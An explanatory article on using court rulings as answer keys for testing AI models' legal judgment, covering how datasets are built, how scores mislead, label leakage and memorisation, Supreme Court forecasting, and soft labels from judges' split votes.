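# Court Rulings as an Answer Key for the Moral and Legal Judgment of AI Models

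## What does it mean to use a court ruling as an answer key?

Legal judgment prediction is the task of inferring a case's outcome from a description of its facts. Researchers give this task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test how well the models handle legal questions and sometimes how closely their judgment of disputed conduct resembles that of people. A researcher takes a case that a court has already decided, gives a model the facts, asks for a verdict, and marks the reply correct if it matches the court's. The outcome the researcher records for each case is its *label*, and the labels together form the *answer key*.

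*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of court rulings as an answer key to the 1950s, when researchers reduced US Supreme Court cases on the right to a lawyer to 26 factual elements, fitted equations to fourteen of the cases and tested them on fourteen more. The survey covers 31 datasets in six languages. The methods have changed almost completely since the 1950s, but an answer still counts as correct if it matches the court's.

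### Why researchers turn to courts

A test of judgment needs an answer key, and paying experts to write one is slow and expensive. Courts already publish rulings that can serve as the answers. The US Supreme Court opinions used in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) are in the public domain because they are works of the federal government. The official Ukrainian register that supplies the cases for *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) holds 99.5 million decisions.

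Judgments also tend to follow a fixed layout, so a short program can split them into their parts. This is one reason researchers often use judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its rules require a judgment to set out the facts, the parties' arguments, the Court's legal reasons and the ruling. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, found this structure particularly suitable for analysis by computer. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) makes the same point about Chinese criminal judgments.

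Court rulings are also attractive because of how judges work. Judges hear both sides, put their names to the result, give reasons that other lawyers can attack, and in many courts may publish a dissent. Their decisions can take away people's money or liberty. In most disputes that reach them, two parties held opposite views and neither gave way. Researchers therefore get questions that divided people, each with an official answer, which is hard to find elsewhere. Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, a benchmark page for Indian cases, understandably calls the court's actual decision the "ground truth". But an official answer settles a dispute whether or not it is true in any further sense, and it can settle a narrower question than it appears to.

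### From judgment to test item

*Handyside v. United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1976) is a good case to follow through the process. Richard Handyside was a London publisher who had bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. In spring 1971 the police seized about 1,200 copies. A magistrates' court convicted Handyside of possessing obscene books for gain, fined him a total of £50 and ordered the books destroyed. An appeal court, the Inner London Quarter Sessions, upheld the decision. Handyside then complained that Britain had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court found no breach of Article 10, by thirteen votes to one, and unanimously found no breach of the other provisions at issue.

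To turn this into a test item, a researcher first extracts the facts. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, did this for about 11,500 Strasbourg cases using regular expressions, which are search patterns that find text by its headings and form. The facts section of *Handyside* describes the book, the raids and the convictions, but it also quotes the English obscenity statute and summarizes the appeal court's judgment. The researcher leaves out the ruling and the Strasbourg judges' own reasoning, which comes later in the document.

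The researcher then reduces the *disposition*, meaning what the court ordered or declared, to a code that serves as the label. For the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the researcher works from a single line at the top of the database entry, which reads "No violation of Art. 10; No violation of P1-1", and so on for two more articles. Under the simplest rule of Chalkidis and colleagues, a case is positive if the Court found a violation of any article and negative otherwise, so *Handyside* is negative. The label omits the dissent and the thirteen judges' reasons.

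The model then gets the facts and a question. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to act as an expert in human rights law and answer with one word, either "Violation" or "No-Violation". The last step is to count how often the answer matches the label.

Researchers have to choose which parts of a judgment to use as input. Aletras and colleagues tried several, including the section with the Court's legal arguments. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) excluded the legal reasoning from the input in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, a dataset of appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Court clerks had told them that outside criminal law, the reasoning takes about 85% of the time spent drafting a decision and the facts about 10%, so a program that needs the reasoning could only be used after most of the work was done. The facts may also contain hints of the outcome, because the court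 writes them itself.

Turning rulings into labels requires decisions about which outcomes to keep and how to group them. Swiss appeals can end in approval, partial approval, dismissal, partial dismissal, inadmissibility, or a "write off", which is used when a case has become pointless, for example after a settlement. Niklaus and colleagues excluded the last two groups because the reasons for those outcomes do not appear in the facts. They also excluded cases where the main request was partly approved and partly dismissed, and counted the remaining partial results as full ones. This reduced the dataset from about 141,600 decisions to 85,300. For the main Indian dataset, as *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) explains, a document with several claims is labelled "accept" if at least one succeeds, so an appellant who wins one claim out of five gets the same label as one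 who wins all five.

Some cases end without a ruling that researchers can study. Aletras and colleagues could use only Strasbourg cases that had reached a published judgment. In 2015 the Court turned away or struck out more than 80,000 applications and gave 891 judgments on the *merits*, meaning the substance of a dispute rather than whether the court may or will hear it.

Sometimes the researcher must also choose which judges' ruling to treat as correct. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) accepts only the decisions of Strasbourg's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber as true and treats those of the ordinary seven-judge Chambers as undetermined. The data can also contain plain mistakes. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) found inconsistent information about violations in roughly 2% of the training cases in a widely used Strasbourg dataset.

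### Four things a label may record

Even if the label for *Handyside* has none of these problems, it is not obvious what a model has got right by answering "no violation".

The thirteen judges who found no violation held that the Convention allowed Britain to seize the book, not that Britain was right to do so. They said that the states of Europe had no uniform conception of morals, and that national authorities, being closer to their own societies, were usually better placed to judge what morals required. The Convention therefore left each state a "margin of appreciation", an area of discretion in which Strasbourg would not overrule it. The Court found that the English judges "were entitled, in the exercise of their discretion, to think" that the book would harm many of its young readers. It saw no contradiction in translations circulating freely in most of the member states, because the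 Convention permits restrictions but never obliges a state to impose them. Britain could also have left the *Schoolbook* alone without breaching Article 10.

A label like this one may stand for any of four things, and people who use it do not always say which they mean.

A ruling used as an answer key may record **what a court will do**. The label is then correct by definition, apart from copying errors, and any method of reaching it is acceptable. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted the votes of US justices from facts such as the month of the oral argument and how often each justice had voted to reverse in the past. Such facts are good grounds for a forecast, though it would be absurd to base a judgment on them.

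A ruling may record **what the law requires**. It is evidence of this, often strong evidence, and a final court's ruling settles the matter for the parties, but it can still be mistaken. The dissenter in *Handyside*, Judge Mosler, accepted nearly all of the majority's reasoning, including the margin of appreciation, but thought the measures were not "necessary", as the Convention required, because they had stopped less than a tenth of the print run. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such hard cases have a right answer. What the law requires also depends on which law is meant. Handyside never disputed that the Quarter Sessions had applied English law correctly; he complained that the result broke the Convention.

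A ruling may record **what really happened**. People naturally read a criminal verdict as a finding that the defendant did it or that the prosecution failed to prove it. Most test items barely test whether a model can work out what happened, since the text already contains the court's version of events. Strasbourg judges have limited powers to find facts and, as Aletras and colleagues point out, mostly rely on what the national courts established. Seven expert witnesses for the prosecution and nine for the defense had given the English appeal court very different opinions on whether the *Schoolbook* would corrupt anyone, and Strasbourg did not try to decide between them.

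Or the ruling may record **what is morally right**. This reading is the furthest from what the judges in *Handyside* said they were deciding. A court applies existing law, which may be unjust and often requires the court to defer to somebody else.

In an easy case, the four agree. The facts are plain, the statute is clear, nobody thinks it unfair, and the court does what everyone expected. The distinction hardly matters for such cases, and a model that gets them wrong is flawed whichever of the four is being tested. But researchers usually turn to courts for the contested cases, where the four differ. A model that answers "violation" in *Handyside* gets the same mark whether it misjudged how deferential the Court would be, read "necessary" as Mosler did, has an accurate idea of what schoolchildren can read without harm, or has a low opinion of censorship.

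The prompt is often about one of the four while the answer key records another. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, the prompt tells the model to decide strictly from the facts and the provisions of the Convention, so it is about what the law requires, but the label is what the Court did. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt is about how a US, English or Irish court "should decide", and a careful model could fairly give a different answer to that than to how the court *would* decide. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) goes further and uses 1,000 Strasbourg decisions on the right to a fair trial as the human standard, measuring how closely ten current models' use of 45 coded case features resembles the Court's. That is reasonable to measure, but whether a closer resemblance is an improvement depends on which of the four one wanted.

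### The main datasets

Most of the literature uses five families of data. One is the US Supreme Court data used by Katz and colleagues, which covers about 28,000 cases and 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015, coded as reverse, affirm or other. Their program predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly.

Work on predicting Strasbourg rulings began with Aletras and colleagues, who used 584 cases and reached an average accuracy of 79% across three articles of the Convention. Chalkidis and colleagues followed with a much larger set, which has labels for each article as well as the yes-or-no label. The 79% figure attracted much attention, but *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes that similar methods were consistently less accurate on larger collections.

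*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset built from 2.68 million Chinese criminal cases, each with a single defendant. Each case is labeled with the relevant article of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term. In one sample entry, the labels for a defendant named Hu are Article 234, intentional injury and twelve months.

In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik and colleagues (2021) collected some 35,000 Indian Supreme Court documents and recorded whether the appeal succeeded. The Swiss appeals, in German, French and Italian, are the fifth family.

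Most of these studies trained classifiers on thousands of labeled cases. Researchers now mostly ask a general-purpose model directly, with no training on the task, but many still use the old data. *Peeking Inside LLMs* uses both the Strasbourg and Indian sets. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) calls the collection by Malik and colleagues the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing, even though *NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) introduced a collection of 702,945 cases, with a third label for appeals that succeed in part.

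Newer benchmarks cover more courts and more kinds of questions. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Taiwanese criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests predictions of how much the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial harm. *AR-BENCH* (2026) has models look for errors in judgments instead of predicting them.

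### Reading a score

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model and the court agree. Taken alone it can mislead badly. Suppose a court hears 100 appeals and reverses the lower court in 70. A model says "reverse" in 90 of them, and in 65 of those the court did reverse. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Court reversed | Court affirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "reverse" | 65 | 25 | 90 |
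| Model says "affirm" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model and the court agree in 65 + 5 = 70 cases, so accuracy is 70%. But someone who answered "reverse" every time, without reading the cases, would also score 70%. The score for always giving the most common outcome is called the *majority baseline*, and this model has only matched it.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by luck. If the model had scattered its 90 "reverse" answers at random, it would on average have hit 90% of the 70 reversals, which is 63, and its 10 "affirm" answers would have hit 10% of the 30 affirmances, which is 3. Chance alone therefore gives 66% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the model covered:

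kappa = (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.12

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Always answering "reverse" scores exactly 0, so the model does only slightly better than that constant answer.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that the court found violations in 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases in one standard Strasbourg set, so it tests language models on a balanced sample of 100 violations and 100 non-violations. Aletras and colleagues also balanced their cases, so their 79% accuracy compares with a baseline of 50%. On the full set of 1,000, 79% would be well below the 89.8% that a model would score by always answering "violation". But a balanced sample no longer resembles the court's real output, so accuracy on it does not show how often the model would be right about the court's next judgment. Better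 models have not eliminated the tendency to favor the common answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4 on Article 10 cases, reports that the model's correct predictions largely track the majority outcome.

Another remedy is to score each outcome separately and average the results, so that the rare outcome counts as much as the common one. Niklaus and colleagues recommend this for the Swiss data, where more than three quarters of appeals fail. On the test set of Chalkidis and colleagues, always answering "violation" would be right about 66% of the time but scores only 39.7 out of 100 on an averaged measure, against 82.0 for their best program. In the Chinese data, ten charges account for 79% of cases. One program that Xiao and colleagues tried named the right charge 97.6% of the time, but it missed most of the rare crimes, so the share of cases it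 caught for each charge averaged only 21.4% across the 202 charges.

These scores ignore how confident the model was in each answer. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In the example above, 65 of the 90 "reverse" answers were correct, or 72%. If the model had given each of those answers a 90% probability, it would have been overconfident. A probability of 72% would have made it well calibrated on those answers, but its kappa would have been no better. Even a program that answered "reverse" with 70% probability in all 100 appeals, without reading any of them, would be perfectly calibrated, because 70 of them were reversed.

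## How much of a high score comes from seeing or remembering the answer?

A model can beat the majority baseline without judging anything. In *Handyside*, for example, a careless researcher might leave the line "No violation of Art. 10" in the text, and the model would only have to find it. This is *label leakage*, which means that the text given to the model contains the answer or strong hints of it. Even if the researcher deletes the line, the statement of facts may still hint at the answer, because the Strasbourg court issued it together with the ruling, and the ruling may have shaped which facts the court included. *Handyside* is also one of the court's best-known judgments, so a language model's training data very probably included it, along with decades of commentary, and the model could answer from memory. Researchers call this *contamination*.

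A model's accuracy score is the same whether it worked out the answer, saw it or remembered it, so researchers have had to design separate tests for seeing and remembering.

### Answers printed in the text

The crudest leakage is the easiest to measure, because a program can exploit it without understanding the text. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) extends the Ukrainian benchmark *UA-Legal-Bench* to the official court registers of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. These registers file each decision under headings such as court type, document form and subject area, and most of the benchmark's labels come directly from those headings. Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that searches the first 1,500 characters of a document for the names of the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it returns the most common answer.

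One Dutch task is to tell a court's decision from an advisory opinion by the Procurator General's office. The scan scored 96% on it, against a majority baseline of 50%. It scored 84% on identifying the type of French court and 66% on identifying the form of Polish judgments, both against a baseline of 33%. The seven language models that Ovcharov ran through Amazon's Bedrock service scored only one to seven points higher than the scan on the Polish task.

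Most of this leakage is built into the documents, since a French court's decision opens with the name of the court. Some of it was accidental, because all 1,000 Lithuanian documents came with a header from the court portal that listed the case type and subject category. When Ovcharov removed the header, the scan's score on one task dropped from 75% to 49%.

Models may not use the answers that appear in their documents, so Ovcharov ran a control that gave them the same documents with a blank marker in place of every mention of a possible answer, including inflected forms. This masking lowered the scan's accuracy to about the majority baseline. The control tested nine models, the seven on Bedrock plus Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the six tasks where answers leaked. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was about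 48 points, when Qwen3 32B went from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch task, barely better than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 5 relied little on the printed answers. It stayed within a point of its earlier score on five tasks and lost 4.2 points on the sixth.

The leakage also hid differences between the models. On the Dutch task, the nine models scored within 0.6 points of one another when the answers were visible, but the best and worst were 47.6 points apart once the answers were masked.

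The control also shows that a keyword scan alone can mislead about how much models rely on visible answers. The scan could identify the type of French court 84% of the time, yet masking the names lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points. On the Polish task, the models scored only slightly higher than the scan before masking, but afterward they still scored 57 to 71%, while the scan's score fell to 33%. Ovcharov had interpreted the Polish result as mere lookup in an earlier version of the paper, and withdrew that interpretation after the control.

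Most of these tasks concern court metadata, namely the type of document and the court that issued it. They don't test judgment, and the 48 points don't measure how much leakage inflates scores for predicting who wins. The audit has one task on outcomes, with 810 French decisions. The model gets the facts section, with the ruling removed, and picks one of seven possible outcomes. On this task the scan recovers nothing and scores 32%, the same as the majority baseline. The seven Bedrock models scored between 30% and 41% (Cohen's kappa of 0.15 to 0.25), and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44.2% (kappa of 0.31).

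These results are poor, but the task is unusual. About 93% of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not reopen the facts. A model given only the facts therefore lacks much of what that court was ruling on. Even so, 44% is far below the figures in much of the literature, including the 99% accuracy that one 2017 study reported on the decisions of French courts.

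### Facts written after the decision

In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) mention that 99% score, and a 98% score for the Strasbourg court, as reasons an outsider might think the problem is solved. They reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for prediction, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more might qualify, but their data are private, so the reviewers could not tell whether all the data predated the judgments.

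Nearly all the others had trained a program to match the facts section of a published judgment, sometimes along with the court's reasoning, to the ruling in the same document. Such a program sorts the texts of finished cases by outcome. As Medvedeva and McBride point out, a lawyer who wants to know how a case was decided "can read it in the judgment". Part of the confusion comes from the word "prediction", which in machine learning covers any assignment of a label, while to a lawyer it means a statement about the future.

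This matters even after the ruling and the reasoning are removed, because the facts in a judgment are themselves a product of judging. The parties start with rival accounts and revise them in answer to each other, and witnesses may say something new at the hearing. The judge, especially in the lower courts, then has to decide whose version to accept. Finally, the judge sets out the facts that matter under the legal rule the court thinks relevant and leaves out the rest. An article that Medvedeva and McBride quote calls the results "highly selective summaries of the original case record", which the decision-makers write to be consistent with the decision.

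Suppose a shop dismisses an employee for theft and the employee sues. Before the hearing, each side has its own account of what happened. Afterwards, the tribunal's statement of facts includes the sentence "The manager did not speak to either of the colleagues who were on shift". That sentence may be entirely true and doesn't state the verdict, but it may still hint at it, because a tribunal that had found the dismissal fair might have had no reason to include that detail.

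An experiment with Strasbourg cases gives some idea of how large the effect is. Medvedeva and colleagues trained programs on the facts in final judgments, and separately on the summaries the Court publishes soon after it receives a complaint. They measured success with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of the cases that belong in a category and puts few others there. The best program scored 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier summaries.

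Some of that gap comes from useful information rather than hints. The final version also includes facts the Court established along the way, which would help an honest judge decide better. This doesn't matter for forecasting, because nobody has the final version in advance, but it matters for testing a model's judgment. Judges apply the law to facts that somebody has found, so it is fair to give a model those facts too. But the selection and wording of the facts also favor the result, which spoils the test, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the useful information.

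The few papers with suitable data report much lower scores. Of those that trained on text, only a Strasbourg study scored above 70%, reaching 75% from the Court's early summaries. A later study with a similar but smaller dataset scored 65 to 68%. Programs scored 67% from plaintiffs' claims and 61% from complaints. Claims and complaints usually give one side's story, so the programs may have had less information than the judge, and these scores may understate what they could do with a full file.

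*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers can keep using judgments if they remove the parts that give away the outcome. The study used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. People judged how far the texts gave the outcome away, and programs did better where the narrative contained revealing cues. When the researchers masked the leaking features and retrained the programs, the scores hardly fell. The programs may never have needed the cues, but it seems at least as likely that the rest of the text carries the same information less openly, since masking a phrase like "failed to investigate" doesn't change which events the judge chose to narrate.

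### Cases the model has met before

Older programs learned only from the cases their makers gave them, but a language model is trained on much of the internet, where court decisions are available. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, a 2025 study of 500 US federal appeals, assumes that the models have "almost certainly seen the original opinion", so it had OpenAI's o1 model rewrite each case with new names, a summary of the facts and the best arguments for each side, with instructions not to hint at who had won. This addresses both leakage and memory, though o1 had presumably seen the opinions too. *Judge AI* (2026) avoids published cases and instead gives a model the materials from an experiment in which human judges had decided the same cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* uses recent Strasbourg cases because early trials showed that models had memorized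 older ones, especially those that had been widely discussed.

In the most extreme cases, a model can get the whole answer from memory. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) studies *backtesting*, in which a researcher asks a model to forecast a past event as if from an earlier date. One test item was *Hargress v. SSA*, a 2018 appeal against the US Social Security Administration. With two of the prompting methods, the model forecast the outcome correctly and with complete confidence. One claim behind a forecast was that the appeal court had decided the case on January 11, 2018, two weeks after the date from which the model was supposed to be forecasting. With two other methods, the model relied on the earlier procedural history and gave the wrong outcome a 15% chance. The same study found less leakage of this kind in legal cases, on average, than in its other forecasting tasks, because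 the models mostly reasoned from older precedent and the history of the case. *Hargress* is therefore an exception, but an accuracy score doesn't show how many such exceptions it includes.

One way to look for memory across a whole dataset is to compare a model's scores on cases from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. Ovcharov compared 4,908 decisions dated up to 2023 with 1,099 from 2025 onward. Every model did slightly worse on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were the reason, the models that could not have seen any decision from 2025 should have lost the most. Two models have published cutoffs early enough to rule out their having seen one, Llama 3.3 (December 2023) and Llama 4 Maverick (August 2024). They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, about the same as the rest, so Ovcharov suspects that the decisions themselves had changed a little.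 This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't show how often models remember who won, because it pools all the tasks. Most of them are about metadata, and a model hardly needs to remember a decision to identify which court issued it.

The other approach is to disguise the case. American judges often cite an earlier case and add its *holding*, the legal point it decided, in parentheses. The CaseHOLD test removes the holding and asks the model to pick it out of five options. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had a model replace every case name and citation with a plausible fictitious one. If GPT-4o had been relying on the names, its score should have dropped sharply, but it only fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

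*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on 406 items. Fictitious names lowered their scores by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Demir also tested the models with only the citation of the earlier case and no passage. Random guessing would pick the right holding 20% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked it 74.4% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, 34.7%.

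The models plainly remember a great deal of case law, but they can mostly do without that memory on CaseHOLD, where the surrounding passage usually points to the right holding. This may not be true of predicting outcomes, because the facts of a close appeal may point both ways, and remembering the result would then help far more. Changing the names also does little to hide a case with unusual facts. A model that knows about *Handyside* would recognize a London publisher with a Danish reference book for schoolchildren whatever the publisher was called.

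### Forecasting cases before the decision

The cleanest remedy is to ask models about cases before the court has ruled, when there is no result to leak or remember. Most work of this kind concerns the US Supreme Court, where briefs and oral argument transcripts are public well before the ruling.

The best-known program, now dated, is by Katz and colleagues, who trained it only on terms earlier than the one it had to predict. It predicted 71.9% of individual votes correctly, and a slightly smaller share of case outcomes. Over the past century, it beat a simple benchmark by nearly 5%. Earlier, for the 2002 term, Ruger and colleagues had compared a program that used six facts about each case with 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The program predicted 75% of the cases correctly, and the experts 59%.

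Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, replaces the coded facts with text. The basis is Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, which Stiglitz trained further on the terms from 2010 to 2023. That makes about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes. For each case the model gets information extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, and gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation then turns the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case. Stiglitz tested the model on the 2024 term, none of which was in its training data, and ran the two older methods on the same term for comparison:

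| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Method of Ruger and colleagues, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd (FantasySCOTUS) | about 80% | 76% |

The most important result is in the top row, where always predicting a reversal is right in 73% of cases because the Court mostly reverses the decisions it agrees to review. The method of Katz and colleagues does two percentage points better, but that small lead depends on information such as the date of the ruling, which can be a clue because a divided Court may take longer. When Stiglitz limited the method to what was known by the end of oral argument, it also scored 73%.

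Stiglitz's model beats the constant answer by nine points. But the Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so nine points is about five cases, and the model's lead over the human crowd is three or four cases. With so few cases, luck alone could shift an accuracy of 82% by some ten points either way. The crowd had an advantage over the model, because its members could read commentary and change their forecasts until just before the ruling, while the model's forecast was fixed when the argument ended. Memory of the results might also have helped the model. Llama 3.1 came out before the term began, but Stiglitz used other, more advanced models to extract information from the filings, and if any of those were trained on later text, their training data could have included the results.

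The crowd was better on votes and worse on cases, which is possible because a forecast can get more votes right and still name the wrong winner. A forecaster who expects a 5–4 reversal and is wrong about one justice in the majority gets eight of nine votes right but the winner wrong. If the Court instead reverses unanimously, the same forecast gets only five votes right but names the right winner. Feldman (2026) stresses this distinction in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, an analysis of 56 signed decisions and 495 votes from the following term.

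The broadest test of general-purpose models covered the following term, which began in October 2025. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every argued case on the merits. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but they conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. Six of the nine justices are conservatives and three are liberals, and members of a bloc often vote together. A model that has learned the blocs can get many votes right without understanding what a case is about.

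The same habit led the four models to predict too many ideologically divided decisions, above all in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a smaller trial on the 2024 term that found the same thing. The writer gave a popular model the briefs in each case, and it predicted unanimity in 21% of cases and a 6–3 split in 42%. In reality, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3.

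Ideology is still a good guide to some cases. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings, and Stiglitz attributes this to the justices dividing along familiar ideological lines. Oral argument also helped, greatly improving the forecasts for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly changing those for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A justice who questions one side harshly hints at the coming vote. That is legitimate evidence for a forecaster, but in a test of whether a model can judge a case, it comes close to showing the model the answer.

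A few forecasts of single cases have been published before the ruling. *The Economist* has been running a program called SCOTUSbot since the summer of 2025, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete with it until July 1, 2026. No overall score for the challenge appears to have been published. The Washington Examiner's *AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’* reports one forecast, that President Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case. He did, but Feldman recalls that a newspaper analysis had rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument. The Examiner's headline quotes Justice Sotomayor, who was worried in April 2026 by how well AI could foresee the Court's rulings. Much of that predictability does not depend on AI, since giving the same answer in every case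 is also often right.

*Chatrie v. United States*, a harder case, concerned a "geofence" warrant that police had used to obtain location records from a suspect's phone. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. In an experiment for the National Law Review, published while the case was still pending, three commercial legal AI products were given the case materials. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Okello Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court then held, 6–3, that obtaining the records was a search, which was Chatrie's central point. The products predicted the direction better than the press had, but none predicted the correct vote. This is only one case, and with only two sides to choose from, a correct prediction could easily be luck.

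These tests may understate what AI can now do. The four models Stillwell and Harrington used all date from 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. Nobody seems to have published a full term of Supreme Court forecasts from a specialized forecaster, and most rulings in the term that opened in October 2026 are still to come.

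## What should the label be when the judges disagree?

A *hard label* records only the winning side, so it treats a narrow ruling the same as a unanimous one. Researchers can keep the difference by using a *soft label*, which records the distribution of opinion. In *Handyside*, the judges voted thirteen to one, so the soft label is 93% "no violation" and 7% "violation".

### From votes to a score

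*Entropy* measures how evenly a vote divided. If a share p of the judges voted for a violation, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split has the maximum of 1 bit. In a seven-judge Strasbourg Chamber, a 4–3 vote has an entropy of 0.99 bits and a 6–1 vote has 0.59 bits, so a single dissent is enough to raise the entropy above half its maximum.

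*Cross-entropy* compares the vote with a model's answer. If the model gives a violation the probability q, its score is

H(p, q) = −[p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q)]

A lower score is better, and the best possible score is the entropy of the vote, which a model reaches when q equals p. With a hard label, the winning side counts as 100% however close the vote was.

Suppose the Court finds a violation in three cases, by 7–0, 6–1 and 4–3. A confident model gives a violation a 95% probability each time, and an unsure model gives it 60%. Their cross-entropies are:

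| Vote | Entropy | Confident, hard label | Unsure, hard label | Confident, soft label | Unsure, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 6–1 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 4–3 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 0.99 |

Hard labels favor the confident model every time. Soft labels favor it in the 6–1 case but favor the unsure model in the 4–3 case, where its 60% is close to the actual 57% share of votes. Soft labels also reduce the penalty for predicting the losing side of a close vote. A model that gave "no violation" a 95% probability in the 4–3 case would score 4.32 against the hard label and 2.50 against the soft one.

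Soft labels can conflict with calibration as researchers usually measure it. If a model gives the winning side 57% in each of 100 cases decided 4–3, its probabilities match the judges' votes. Against hard labels, however, it is right 100% of the time with only 57% confidence, which is a calibration error of 43 points. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) accordingly calls calibration to majority labels "ill-posed" where people genuinely disagree, and points to LeWiDi-2025, a shared test that scores models against the whole distribution of human answers.

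Whether a model should match the split in the judges' votes depends on what the label is meant to record. If it records the outcome, a forecaster who is certain that a court will reverse by 5–4 should give "reverse" a probability near 100%, not 56%, which is only the majority's share of the vote. If it records what the law requires, and the law has an answer, a 4–3 vote means that at least three judges were wrong, not that the complaint is 57% valid. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for human labels in general, treating the recovery of one true label from annotators who make errors as a different task from matching the distribution of their answers. Soft labels, which record the split, are best suited to testing whether a model can identify which questions divide competent judges.

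### Split votes in Strasbourg

Xu and colleagues ran that test in 2024. Strasbourg judgments announce votes in set phrases, such as "Holds, by nine votes to eight, that there has been no violation", so the researchers could extract the votes with search patterns. Their dataset, SV-ECHR, covers about 11,000 cases and ten articles of the Convention. A case often involves several articles, and the judges vote on each, so each entry pairs a case with one article that the applicant says the state violated. The judges split on 1,207 of the 17,604 pairs, or about 7%. In roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes, only one judge dissented.

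Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes of disagreement into two groups. Some lie in the case. The law may be open to several readings, the account of the facts may be long or inconsistent, or the law may have no ready answer for the social and political setting. Others lie in the judges, who come from different legal cultures and hold different values. Their views may change over time, and so may the case law. The researchers also allowed for careless mistakes but expected few.

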